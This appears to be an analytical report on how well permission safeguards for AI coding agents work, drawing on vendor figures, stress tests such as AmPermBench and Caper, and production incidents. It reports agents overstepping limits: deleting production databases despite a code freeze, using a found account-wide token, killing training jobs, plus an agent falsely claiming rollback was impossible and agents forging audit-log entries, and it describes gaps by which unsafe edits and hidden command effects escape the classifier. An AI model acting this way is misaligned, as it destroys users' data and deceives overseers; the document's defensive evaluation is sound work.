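Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

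These cases show that the classifier can catch serious actions in real work, including some that no attacker prompted, but they don't show how often it does. Three catches would correspond on average to fewer than one miss if the classifier misses 17% of such actions, and to seven if it misses 70%. Anthropic could report the same three cases at either rate, and it does not say how many others it had to choose from.

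The company could supply better evidence from its own records. Its incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a compute cluster and another that tried to alter a production database. Auto mode is now the default for all internal use of Claude Code, so the company could report logged incidents per thousand sessions before and after that change. Those rates would be far more informative than three catches.

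Vorwerck says a team's own analysis of its transcripts found denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. False alarms alone could account for that figure. At the March false-block rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would contain at least one false block if the errors were independent. Kunsman said the blocks he had seen made sense, which is some evidence against this explanation, but he is one satisfied user in an article that Anthropic published to promote the feature.

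The customers in that article also use other controls, so if they have had few accidents, the classifier can be only part of the reason. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings. Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside services through a proxy with its own checks. At Garner Health, a platform manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

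### More work means more exposure

Greater exposure can offset a safeguard's benefit, and auto mode appears to increase exposure. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

If output rises by 25%, harm per pull request must fall by more than 20% for total harm to fall, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The drop from 6.3% to 2.4% is about 62%, which would easily outweigh the extra output if it applied to all work. The 25% may also overstate the increase that auto mode causes, since productive developers may be more likely to adopt it.

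Pull requests are a poor measure of exposure, though, because an agent can do damage at any step before it opens one. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four auto mode sessions open at once. He also described an agent that ran experiments from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, and a run that long can involve a great many commands.

If a developer ran four sessions at a time instead of one, each the same length as before, and harm per session fell in the same proportion as Anthropic's percentages (from 6.3% to 2.4%), total harm would rise by about half, since 4 × 2.4 ÷ 6.3 is about 1.5.

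In Claude Code, experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. Overnight runs lack this check, so a mistake at 11 p.m. can spread until morning. Zhou also said that only auto mode makes overnight runs possible. The realistic baseline for that work is no agent running at all, and any harm the agent does is additional.

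The work has value too, and a company might reasonably accept some extra harm in return. But it needs to estimate the total harm to decide, and a vendor's figure for harm per session doesn't include the growth in sessions.

More output also puts pressure on code reviewers. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the company's developers produce 51% more code changes a month than a year earlier, and that the changes people merge are about twice as long. They attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen.

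### What other companies disclose

The Meta paper has fuller outcome data than any comparable disclosure, although it covers finished code, not an agent's commands. Meta's RADAR system reviews code changes and merges those it classifies as safe. It reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

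Meta sends changes to RADAR because they look low-risk, so those changes would have a low incident rate even if the automated review added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. They also report incidents only as ratios, so a reader can't calculate how many occurred. Still, they counted actual incidents and gave the number of changes reviewed, which is more than the makers of coding agents have done.

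OpenAI's field data mostly concern interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. After the seven refusals in their illustration, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. They don't say how many of the seven requests were dangerous.

Cursor's published rates of blocks and interruptions have the same limitation. Gomes and McPeak add that some enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The comparison shows that Auto-review interrupts people less, but not how well it catches harmful actions, because a safeguard that approved everything would reduce interruptions even further.

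### Figures to ask for

A buyer who wants to know how a safeguard performs in real use should ask the vendor for:

- the number of sessions and checked actions in each mode, the number flagged, and the rule for flagging them;
- the number of harmful sessions at each severity level, including those found in a random sample of *unflagged* sessions;
- separate results for sessions in which the agent could reach production systems;
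- results for the same users before and after they changed mode, or from a rollout in random order;
- the share of blocks that human reviewers judged correct, from a random sample;
- how often human graders agreed with the model's grades in each mode, without knowing which mode they were grading;
- the change in sessions, actions and unattended hours per user, and how long people took to discover harm.

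A vendor may refuse some of these requests to protect privacy or commercial secrets, but most of the answers are totals that reveal nothing about individual customers.

Companies can also collect some of this information themselves. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes exporting logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of agents' actions, and network requests that the sandbox allowed or denied. OpenAI's security team has an AI agent that uses these logs to sort through alerts. The logs record what an agent did, but a person who knows the systems still has to decide whether it was harmful. Even if a team carefully reads 300 randomly chosen sessions and finds no serious harm, it can't rule out a true rate of about 1%.

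## Independent stress tests

In a stress test, researchers choose a kind of case they expect to be difficult for the safeguard, build many examples of it and count the errors. This can locate a weakness precisely, whereas data from real sessions mix easy cases with hard ones and so show little about where a safeguard fails. However, the error rate from a stress test applies only to the chosen cases, which may be rare in ordinary use.

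Two groups of outside researchers stress-tested auto mode in 2026. One used requests with unclear limits, and the other used commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do.

### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* appeared on 4 April, eleven days after auto mode's launch. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for four routine operations tasks: cancelling compute jobs, clearing stored files, restarting services and deleting old branches. The user's aim is always clear, but the limits of the task may not be. The researchers varied how specifically the request named its target, how many things the operation could affect, and whether the system was for development or production.

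Each request had a list, written in advance, of what the agent was allowed to change and what it had to leave alone. In one production case, the agent may cancel job-prod-4812-a but must not touch four other jobs, including job-prod-4812-s. An agent that selects jobs by the number 4812 will cancel job-prod-4812-s as well.

The agents took 253 actions that changed something. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

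| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project file edits, never checked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these requests a block did not indicate that an action was unsafe. Retries account for some of the false blocks. When auto mode refused a legitimate restart, the agent often tried again one service at a time, and each new refusal counted as another false block.

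The 51 unsafe edits happened when agents couldn't find the command-line tool for a job and instead changed the file that recorded the system's state. The exemption for such edits relies on later review, which doesn't help if the change has already taken effect. In the file-clearing tasks, where agents made these edits most often, auto mode missed 92.9% of unsafe actions, though it caught a few attempts to write made-up entries into audit logs. In the job-cancelling tasks, agents found the proper tool more often, and the miss rate was 53.1%.

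The classifier's decisions also seemed to depend more on the size of an operation than on whose property it affected. It tended to flag commands that deleted several branches at once, but it rarely flagged the deletion of a single, precisely named branch that the user had not authorised. The researchers suggest that it treats bulk operations as risky and doesn't check whether the user may touch each target. That check would often require the results of earlier commands, which the classifier doesn't receive. The finding is tentative because the mix of tasks also changed as the operations got larger.

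The classifier performed poorly on production systems. Its false-block rate there was 34.8%, compared with 9.2% on development systems, and it missed 74.7% of unsafe production actions. The researchers suggest asking for confirmation of high-risk operations instead of refusing them outright, which would at least make false blocks less disruptive.

Final outcomes were almost the same with and without auto mode. Agents completed 42 tasks safely (32.8%) with it and 38 (29.7%) without it. Each request ran only once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. A single missed action is enough to make a task unsafe, which is probably one reason catching 27 unsafe actions helped so little.

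### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Much of the gap between that figure and the 81% exists because they measure different things, so the 81% is a weaker refutation than it first appears.

The first part of the difference comes from coverage. Anthropic scored only its classifier, while the 81% also includes 51 edits that the classifier never received, so the 70.3% is the closer comparison.

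The denominators also differ. Anthropic's staff picked out 52 actions from many sessions. The 142 unsafe actions in AmPermBench came from at most 128 requests, and one misunderstood request could produce several of them. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole requests to calculate their 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The clustering makes the figure less precise but doesn't explain why it is so high.

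Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the test cases. In AmPermBench, the user has always asked for the kind of operation the agent performs, and the unsafe target often looks much like a permitted one. Nearly every case therefore tests the classifier's known tendency to infer more consent than the user gave. Anthropic's 52 actions included such cases, but presumably also more obvious ones, such as an agent searching for credentials nobody had mentioned.

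The same classifier could produce both results. Suppose it misses 70% of unsafe actions when the request is ambiguous and 6% of all others. If one dangerous action in six follows an ambiguous request, its overall miss rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 70\% + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 6\% \approx 17\%$$

If half of them do, the rate is 38%. These shares are invented, but they show how much a team's miss rate can depend on the way its members write requests.

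The false-block rates are compatible for the same reason. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% on its employees' ordinary actions, few of which would have involved deleting or restarting anything in production. Almost all the actions in AmPermBench look dangerous, even the harmless ones.

### Simulated tools and an early version

AmPermBench's most important limit is probably its simulated environment. The researchers replaced the real command-line tools with stand-ins and stored the state of jobs and objects in project files. On a real computing cluster, a server keeps the list of running jobs, so editing a local text file would not cancel any of them. The benchmark therefore made it unusually easy to do damage with an edit, and the share of actions that skipped the classifier (36.8%) may be much lower elsewhere.

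The gap still matters to teams that describe their infrastructure in files. If software watches a folder and automatically applies its contents, an edit to a settings file can change a live system without any further command from the agent. In many other setups, somebody has to push or apply the change first, and the classifier may catch it at that step.

The study also tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model, Claude Opus, used the lists of permitted targets to judge whether each action was unsafe. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and disagreed with the judge on six. Reversing those six labels lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%, but this check is weak because it assumes the judge was right about every action the person didn't label. If the judge was wrong equally often across all 253 actions, about 30 of its labels are mistaken. Even if all 30 were harmless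 actions that the judge had counted as misses, the miss rate would still be about 76%, so errors in judging can't explain the result.

The test's age is a better reason for caution, because Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and many of its rules. Two of the newer rules closely match what AmPermBench tests. Version 2.1.195 of Claude Code added a rule to block changes to a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named, such as a command that also cancels other people's jobs. Version 2.1.200 added a rule to block the deletion of databases and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

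Teams can now supply some of the missing context too. Their own scripts can attach a note to a command's result, and the classifier receives the note but not the result. A team could use the note to record who owns a job, for example. But someone has to write the script and decide which facts to include.

The exemption for file edits has changed much less. The classifier now checks edits to protected files, including Git settings and editor and package manager configuration. In September, protected files didn't include infrastructure definitions, deployment settings or a database file inside the project. A rerun of AmPermBench might well show fewer missed commands, but auto mode would still let through every unsafe edit to an ordinary project file.

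### The same command with different effects

Sometimes the classifier checks a command but cannot tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make". The same command deletes a folder of temporary files in one project but the source code and the repository's history in another, because a file called the Makefile defines what "clean" means in each project.

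Their alternative, called Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and records what the command reads, changes and tries to contact.
3. It condenses the record into a report of a few kilobytes, including the actual changes to small text files.
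4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the container keeps the new state. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

To test the idea, the researchers built YoloFS-Ext, a set of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request involves running a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, another group's benchmark, in which doing what the user asked can leak a password, destroy data or weaken security.

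| Approver | Tasks harmed, SABER | Tasks harmed, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a simpler agent program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode figures do not describe the product Anthropic ships. The researchers ran the official Claude Code program with Anthropic's rules, but used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Anthropic designed its rules for its own models, and nobody knows how Claude would have scored. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because those runs used the same agent and approving model.

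On YoloFS-Ext, this version of auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 3.9% of the matching safe tasks. Harm occurred in fewer than 96% of the dangerous tasks mainly because the agent didn't always run the tool unchanged; the approval check contributed almost nothing to the reduction.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, Caper's approver needed a report of what the command had actually done to reduce both harm and false blocks; being stricter wasn't enough. With that report, harm fell to 7.8% and the approver blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. When it had the whole conversation but no report of effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the twins. Having the model read the files involved and predict what the command would do lowered harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

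This finding probably applies to the shipped product, even though the 62.7% figure doesn't. Auto mode's classifier receives file contents only if the agent wrote them during the session, so it usually can't determine what an existing script does. A better model could flag unfamiliar scripts more often, but it would then flag more harmless ones too.

One SABER task resembles ordinary production work. A user asked the agent to run a database migration with "make migrate", and the auto mode setup allowed the command, which also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so its approver refused the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

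Seeing the effects didn't help with every kind of harm. Inside Claude Code, Caper reduced information leaks on SABER from 18.5% of the relevant tasks to 2.2%, but it did slightly worse than auto mode on data destruction (18.2% versus 13.0%). That difference is only a few tasks. If it is real, this may be because a command's text often already shows that it will delete something, and the hard part is deciding whether the user wanted the deletion.

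Caper's main limit for production use is that a snapshot can only undo changes inside the container. If a command sends an email or changes a live database on another server, the effect is real even during the trial run. Caper turns the network off to prevent this, but then the trial doesn't show what the live system would have done. A team could rehearse a migration on a copy of its database if the copy is similar enough to the original.

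The experiment also favoured Caper in some ways. Caper's designers built YoloFS-Ext themselves around hidden effects and revised SABER's scoring after finding false alarms. Under the original scoring, the standalone version of Caper still did better than auto mode (9.0% harmed against 16.0%). Neither benchmark included a malicious tool that behaves well when it detects a trial run. Caper also checks only shell commands and leaves file edits to the agent program, so it doesn't close the gap that AmPermBench exposed.

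In these small projects, taking the snapshot and tracing the command added only about half a second to each approved command, and the median decision took 3.2 seconds. Wu and colleagues still recommend using Caper together with sandboxing and human review for high-stakes actions.

### When the evidence of permission is available

In both tests, the approver often lacked a fact it needed, such as who owned a job or what a script did. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails judge correctly when they do have the facts. It didn't include auto mode, but its results help separate poor judgment from missing information.

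One stress test uses fifty scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as a refund. Each scenario has four versions. The evidence permits the operation in two of them but not in the other two, for example because a manager has withdrawn the employee's authority. A guardrail that always approves or always refuses therefore gets half the versions wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions independently, and all three agreed on 186.

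Two of the eight guardrail setups, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It looks for harmful content, and nothing in the wording of an unauthorised refund is offensive or dangerous.

So a capable model can follow permissions very well when it has the policy and the evidence, but real coding sessions seldom provide either so clearly. The result suggests that giving auto mode's classifier better information could help more than rewording its instructions, which Anthropic had already tried without success.

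The study also shows how block counts can mislead. In one setup, a small model had to explain its findings in a set format. It let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but only 22 of those blocks were correct refusals. In the other 58 cases, the software couldn't read the model's answer and stopped the operation by default. The same setup completed just 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced the model to use a readable format, it still let through no forbidden operations and completed 71 permitted ones.

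Claude Code denies an action when its classifier's answer is unreadable, and it leaves that denial out of its list of recently denied actions. Denying the action is the safe choice, but anyone who counts every denied action as a threat the classifier detected will overrate the classifier.

A second guardrail is not always an improvement. Jing and colleagues tested this on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring approval from gpt-oss-safeguard as well removed that error but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had approved. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to a weaker model removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight legitimate requests that the weaker model had approved. A team adding a second check should find out which errors it corrects before relying on it.

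### Rules written for the agent

Many teams also write their limits into a file that the agent reads at the start of a session. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a simple filter that blocks forbidden requests without using a model. The agents, which included Claude Code and Codex, ran with their permission prompts off, so the experiment did not test auto mode or Auto-review.

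Three of the agents faced temptations such as a destructive shortcut or an instruction planted in the material they had to read. They tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked every attempt. With so few attempts, Dhuri couldn't tell whether the file made any difference. Because of a mistake in the run script, most of the boundary tests with the file ran only behind the gate, so there is little evidence of what agents with a rules file do when nothing stops them.

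The file had one unwelcome effect. One of its rules called for a safeguard against duplicate requests, while another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex followed the first rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task and lost less than 2.5 points. An agent can therefore follow a written rule and still not do what the rule's author intended.

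In auto mode, the classifier also reads the project's instruction file, so it may still block an action that breaks a rule the agent ignored. But the classifier has to interpret that rule, while a fixed deny rule needs no interpretation.

### How common the hard cases are

Researchers choose how many dangerous cases a stress test contains. In AmPermBench, 56% of the actions that changed something were unsafe, and half the tasks in YoloFS-Ext contain a sabotaged tool. Such cases are much rarer in ordinary projects. The 81% applies only to unsafe actions that resemble those in the benchmark.

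None of these studies measured how often such cases arise in normal work. Dhuri's agents rarely crossed boundaries, even in an experiment designed to make them do so, but the experiment used small practice projects with a few planted traps. Operations staff may write vague clean-up requests every day, while an application developer may never ask an agent to cancel a job. The frequency will differ between teams, so each team has to measure it from its own requests and logs.

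A team can look for the gaps without knowing that rate. It can check whether editing any file in the repository automatically changes a live system, and which scripts the agent can run against production data. If a settings file takes effect as soon as somebody saves it, auto mode's default checks will not stop an unsafe edit to it, however well the classifier scores on commands.

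## Production incidents involving AI agents

Unlike stress tests, which use cases that researchers have built, incident reports describe what happens when an agent makes a mistake on a live system and the owner's controls don't stop it. Four well-documented cases, one at Replit, one at PocketOS and two at Amazon, involved different agents and controls. They show which controls were missing or failed, but they don't test Anthropic's classifier because none of them involved auto mode.

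### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. He declared a code freeze and, according to SFist (2025), told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted his production database anyway. Adversa AI, a company that sells security controls for agents, reports in *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

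Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and calling this unacceptable (quoted in Fortune, 2025). An agent doing development work therefore had write access to live data. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, with nothing in the platform to enforce it.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he tried a rollback and it worked. Masad said Replit had backups that a user could restore with one click, according to NDTV. This safeguard limited the damage, but Lemkin could easily have missed it if he had believed the agent.

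The agent's account of its motives deserves no more trust. Tom's Hardware reports that it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model will produce an explanation when asked, but that explanation is not a record of what caused the action.

Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but can't make them. Lemkin had tried to get roughly the same restriction with an instruction.

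### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent hit a credential mismatch and, to fix it, set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, a stored key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request that deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

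Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. He also writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to the whole account, but says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and concedes that the setup screens didn't make the choice obvious.

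Crane's complaint is still partly right, because none of those narrower tokens is limited to one kind of operation. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to production could probably have deleted the database too.

Nobody approved the deletion, and Railway's API ran any authenticated request without asking for confirmation. Crane's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions were meant to prevent destructive actions. But the rule that the agent later quoted mentions only Git commands such as force-push, so deleting a volume violates the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

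Crane also cites Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that "can stop" commands that would destroy production environments. That wording doesn't promise that they will stop every such command. He doesn't mention which approval setting was on, so an outsider can't tell whether Cursor's safeguard checked the request and allowed it or never checked it.

Railway had made its own safety claim in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, in which Abdelwahab described a 48-hour grace period for undoing deletions. The grace period applied to deletions made in the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. It therefore didn't protect against deletions by scripts and agents, which use the API and are more likely than dashboard users to delete a database in nine seconds.

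Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. It eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and the customer's ordinary backups had only looked unavailable.

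Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider how it presents token permissions. Abdelwahab said "this issue can't happen moving forward". This claim is reasonable if he means instant, permanent loss through this one request. But an agent with an account-wide token can still delete a volume, and the owner then has 48 hours to notice and undo the deletion.

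He makes a stronger claim about Railway's new connector for AI tools, saying that because it offers a fixed set of operations, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the PocketOS agent called the API directly, using a token it had found on disk. Limiting the connector's operations doesn't prevent this if an agent can still find such a token.

### Amazon's cloud outage in December

Amazon's cases are harder to judge because the company disputes much of the press coverage. In December 2025 its coding agent Kiro ran into a problem in a production environment and decided to delete and rebuild the environment, according to a Financial Times report that Adversa AI summarises. This took down Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China.

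Kiro normally needed approval from two people before changing production. In this incident, it had inherited the permissions of an engineer with unusually broad access, and the approval requirement never triggered. Engineers rebuilt the environment from backups and templates.

Amazon blamed user error. In a statement that GeekWire quotes, it said the outage came from "a misconfigured role" and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. In Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, the company also calls the interruption "brief", although the newspaper reported that it lasted 13 hours.

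In both versions, a person or an AI agent had more access than intended. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But a two-person rule is meant to prevent bad decisions whoever makes them, and according to the newspaper, the broad role bypassed that rule. Adversa AI reports that Amazon later required peer review for all production changes.

### Amazon's retail outages in March

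Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week in March 2026. In one, customers couldn't check out, see prices or reach their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages, and Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes from it. Amazon then published a rebuttal.

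| | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's public statement |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| AI's part | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were among the factors in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| What went wrong | Safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established" | An engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far |
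| New approval rules | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion looks bad but doesn't settle who is right, because an editor could have removed the line because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

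Much of the conflict between the note and Amazon's statement comes from their different scopes. The note described a trend over several months, while Amazon's statement covers one week of outages. "AI-assisted changes" is also much broader than "AI-written code", since it could include an engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and types the change by hand. Both accounts of AI's role could therefore be literally true. Amazon's further statement that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because an AI tool had supplied the bad advice. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, mocked the distinction.

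Still, Amazon has a point about the engineering. People often act on bad advice from colleagues as well as machines, and a well-designed system keeps one engineer's mistake from taking down the checkout.

The accounts of the new review rules also conflict less than they appear to. The claim about senior engineers comes from the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, and Amazon's denial appears to be a response to it. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on those systems must document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. As described, the rule applies to those systems whether or not anyone used AI, so Amazon could have adopted it without introducing a special rule for AI users.

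Such a rule is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide whether a change that began with a chatbot's suggestion counts as AI-assisted. Neither side's account shows whether a second person had reviewed the change behind the wiki incident.

### Which controls might have worked

The table gives a judgment of what each control would probably have done. Nobody has rerun these incidents, so the entries are informed guesses.

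| Incident | Permission classifier | Narrower credentials | Separate backups | Enforced approval |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Replit | Good chance of a block | Would have prevented it | Existed, and worked | Would have stopped the deletion until Lemkin agreed |
| PocketOS | Good chance of a block | Would have prevented it if limited to domain changes | Existed off-site, but recovery was slow | A confirmation outside the agent's control would have stopped it |
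| Amazon, Kiro | Uncertain | Would have triggered the approval rule | Existed, and worked | Existed, but the broad role bypassed it |
| Amazon, wiki advice | None, because a person made the change | Might have limited the spread | Unknown | A second reviewer might have caught it |

The PocketOS deletion is the sort of overeager behaviour that Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to catch. The agent could still have found the token, but the classifier would have checked the deletion request. Nothing in the task as Crane describes it asked for a deletion, so there was little the classifier could have mistaken for consent. It could still have let the request through, but the request would always have failed if the token had lacked permission to delete.

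In auto mode, Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes should also have counted against the deletion, unless the system had lost that instruction when it condensed 12 days of conversation. A development agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if the agent has lost the instruction.

The Kiro incident is less clear. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a broken environment, deleting and rebuilding it is one legitimate repair, and a classifier could easily treat that as part of the request. The classifier would also need information showing that customers depended on the environment.

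A destructive command can look harmless. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a live database, and the agent ran a command called "prisma migrate diff". The name suggests a comparison, but one of the command's options specifies a scratch database for the tool to wipe first, and the agent had entered the live database's address. This affected all 22 tables. A classifier could have caught the error only with information about what the option does and which address was live. The account rests on a single Reddit post about a personal project, though the mechanism is plausible.

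A person reviewing an agent's commands may also miss a destructive one. Adversa AI describes an October 2025 incident in which a Claude Code user with permission prompts turned on approved a deletion command that expanded to cover far more than it appeared to. He lost every file he owned on that system.

Backups matter most when every other control has failed, but they help only if the agent can't delete them too. In February 2026, Claude Code ran infrastructure commands that deleted the production setup of the teaching platform DataTalks.Club. According to the AI Incident Database, this also deleted the database's automated snapshots and put two and a half years of data at risk. Amazon's cloud division reportedly restored a snapshot later. As with PocketOS, the customer depended on a copy that only the hosting company could reach.

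A safety classifier might even make an incident worse. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reports that in July 2026 Claude Code began deleting everything it could reach while trying to clear a cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in India. The classifier had allowed the deletion command, then twice blocked the agent's attempts to stop it. The account may be unreliable, because it comes from one website and part of its technical explanation is wrong. The deletion command it describes can't raise its own privileges. But if the sequence of events is right, a false block can do far more harm than the single retry that Anthropic describes as usual.

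### What incident reports can prove

One confirmed incident can show that a route to harm exists. PocketOS's loss in April 2026, for example, showed Railway customers that a token created for domain changes could cause harm. A single incident can also disprove an absolute claim, such as a promise that a safeguard blocks every destructive action. But it is only weak evidence against the claim that a safeguard reduces risk, because that claim already allows for failures.

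Incident reports help trace which controls failed and in what order, but early ones can be badly wrong. Crane wrote his account while he still believed that three months of data were gone, so anyone who read only that would conclude that Railway had no usable backup. Railway's account leaves out how long the customer went without an answer.

Such stories can't show how often AI-assisted changes cause outages, because they leave out how many changes were made in total. Amazon has said it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that it supplied no data to support this. Suppose that AI-assisted changes caused 30 of a company's 100 outages in a year. If 60% of all changes were AI-assisted, those changes were less than a third as likely as others to cause an outage. If only 10% were,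 they were almost four times as likely.

Counting incidents can't show which product is safer. Three of the nine cases in Adversa AI's review involved Claude Code and two involved Cursor, but a popular product can appear more often even if each session is safer. Adversa AI also has a product to sell. Its review suggests that "maybe half" of the cases happened because users switched off the guardrails, but its table lists them as off in only two.

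The public also hears about only some incidents. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on X, where both vendors' executives responded. Amazon's internal note became public because someone showed it to a newspaper. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an agent that deleted about 48,000 live files, and its source was a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A company that restores a lost database before outsiders notice has little reason to tell anyone. Successful blocks rarely become news unless a vendor chooses some to publish, as Anthropic did with three of its own.

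Even people who collect incidents miss well-known ones. Adversa AI's review of agents that deleted data between June 2025 and July 2026 lists nine cases but omits PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

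## Calculating the risk that remains

A team can learn from incident reports how an agent might destroy a database, but it has to estimate from its own data how many such events to expect next year. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is finding the numbers.

### The formula and an example

The expected number of harmful events in a year is

$$E = N \times a \times m \times s$$

Here *N* is the number of sessions in the year, *a* is the number of dangerous attempts per session, *m* is the safeguard's miss rate, and *s* is the share of missed actions that later controls also fail to stop. One such control is a deployment gate, a check that a change must pass before it reaches the live system. Multiplying *E* by the average loss per event gives the expected loss for the year.

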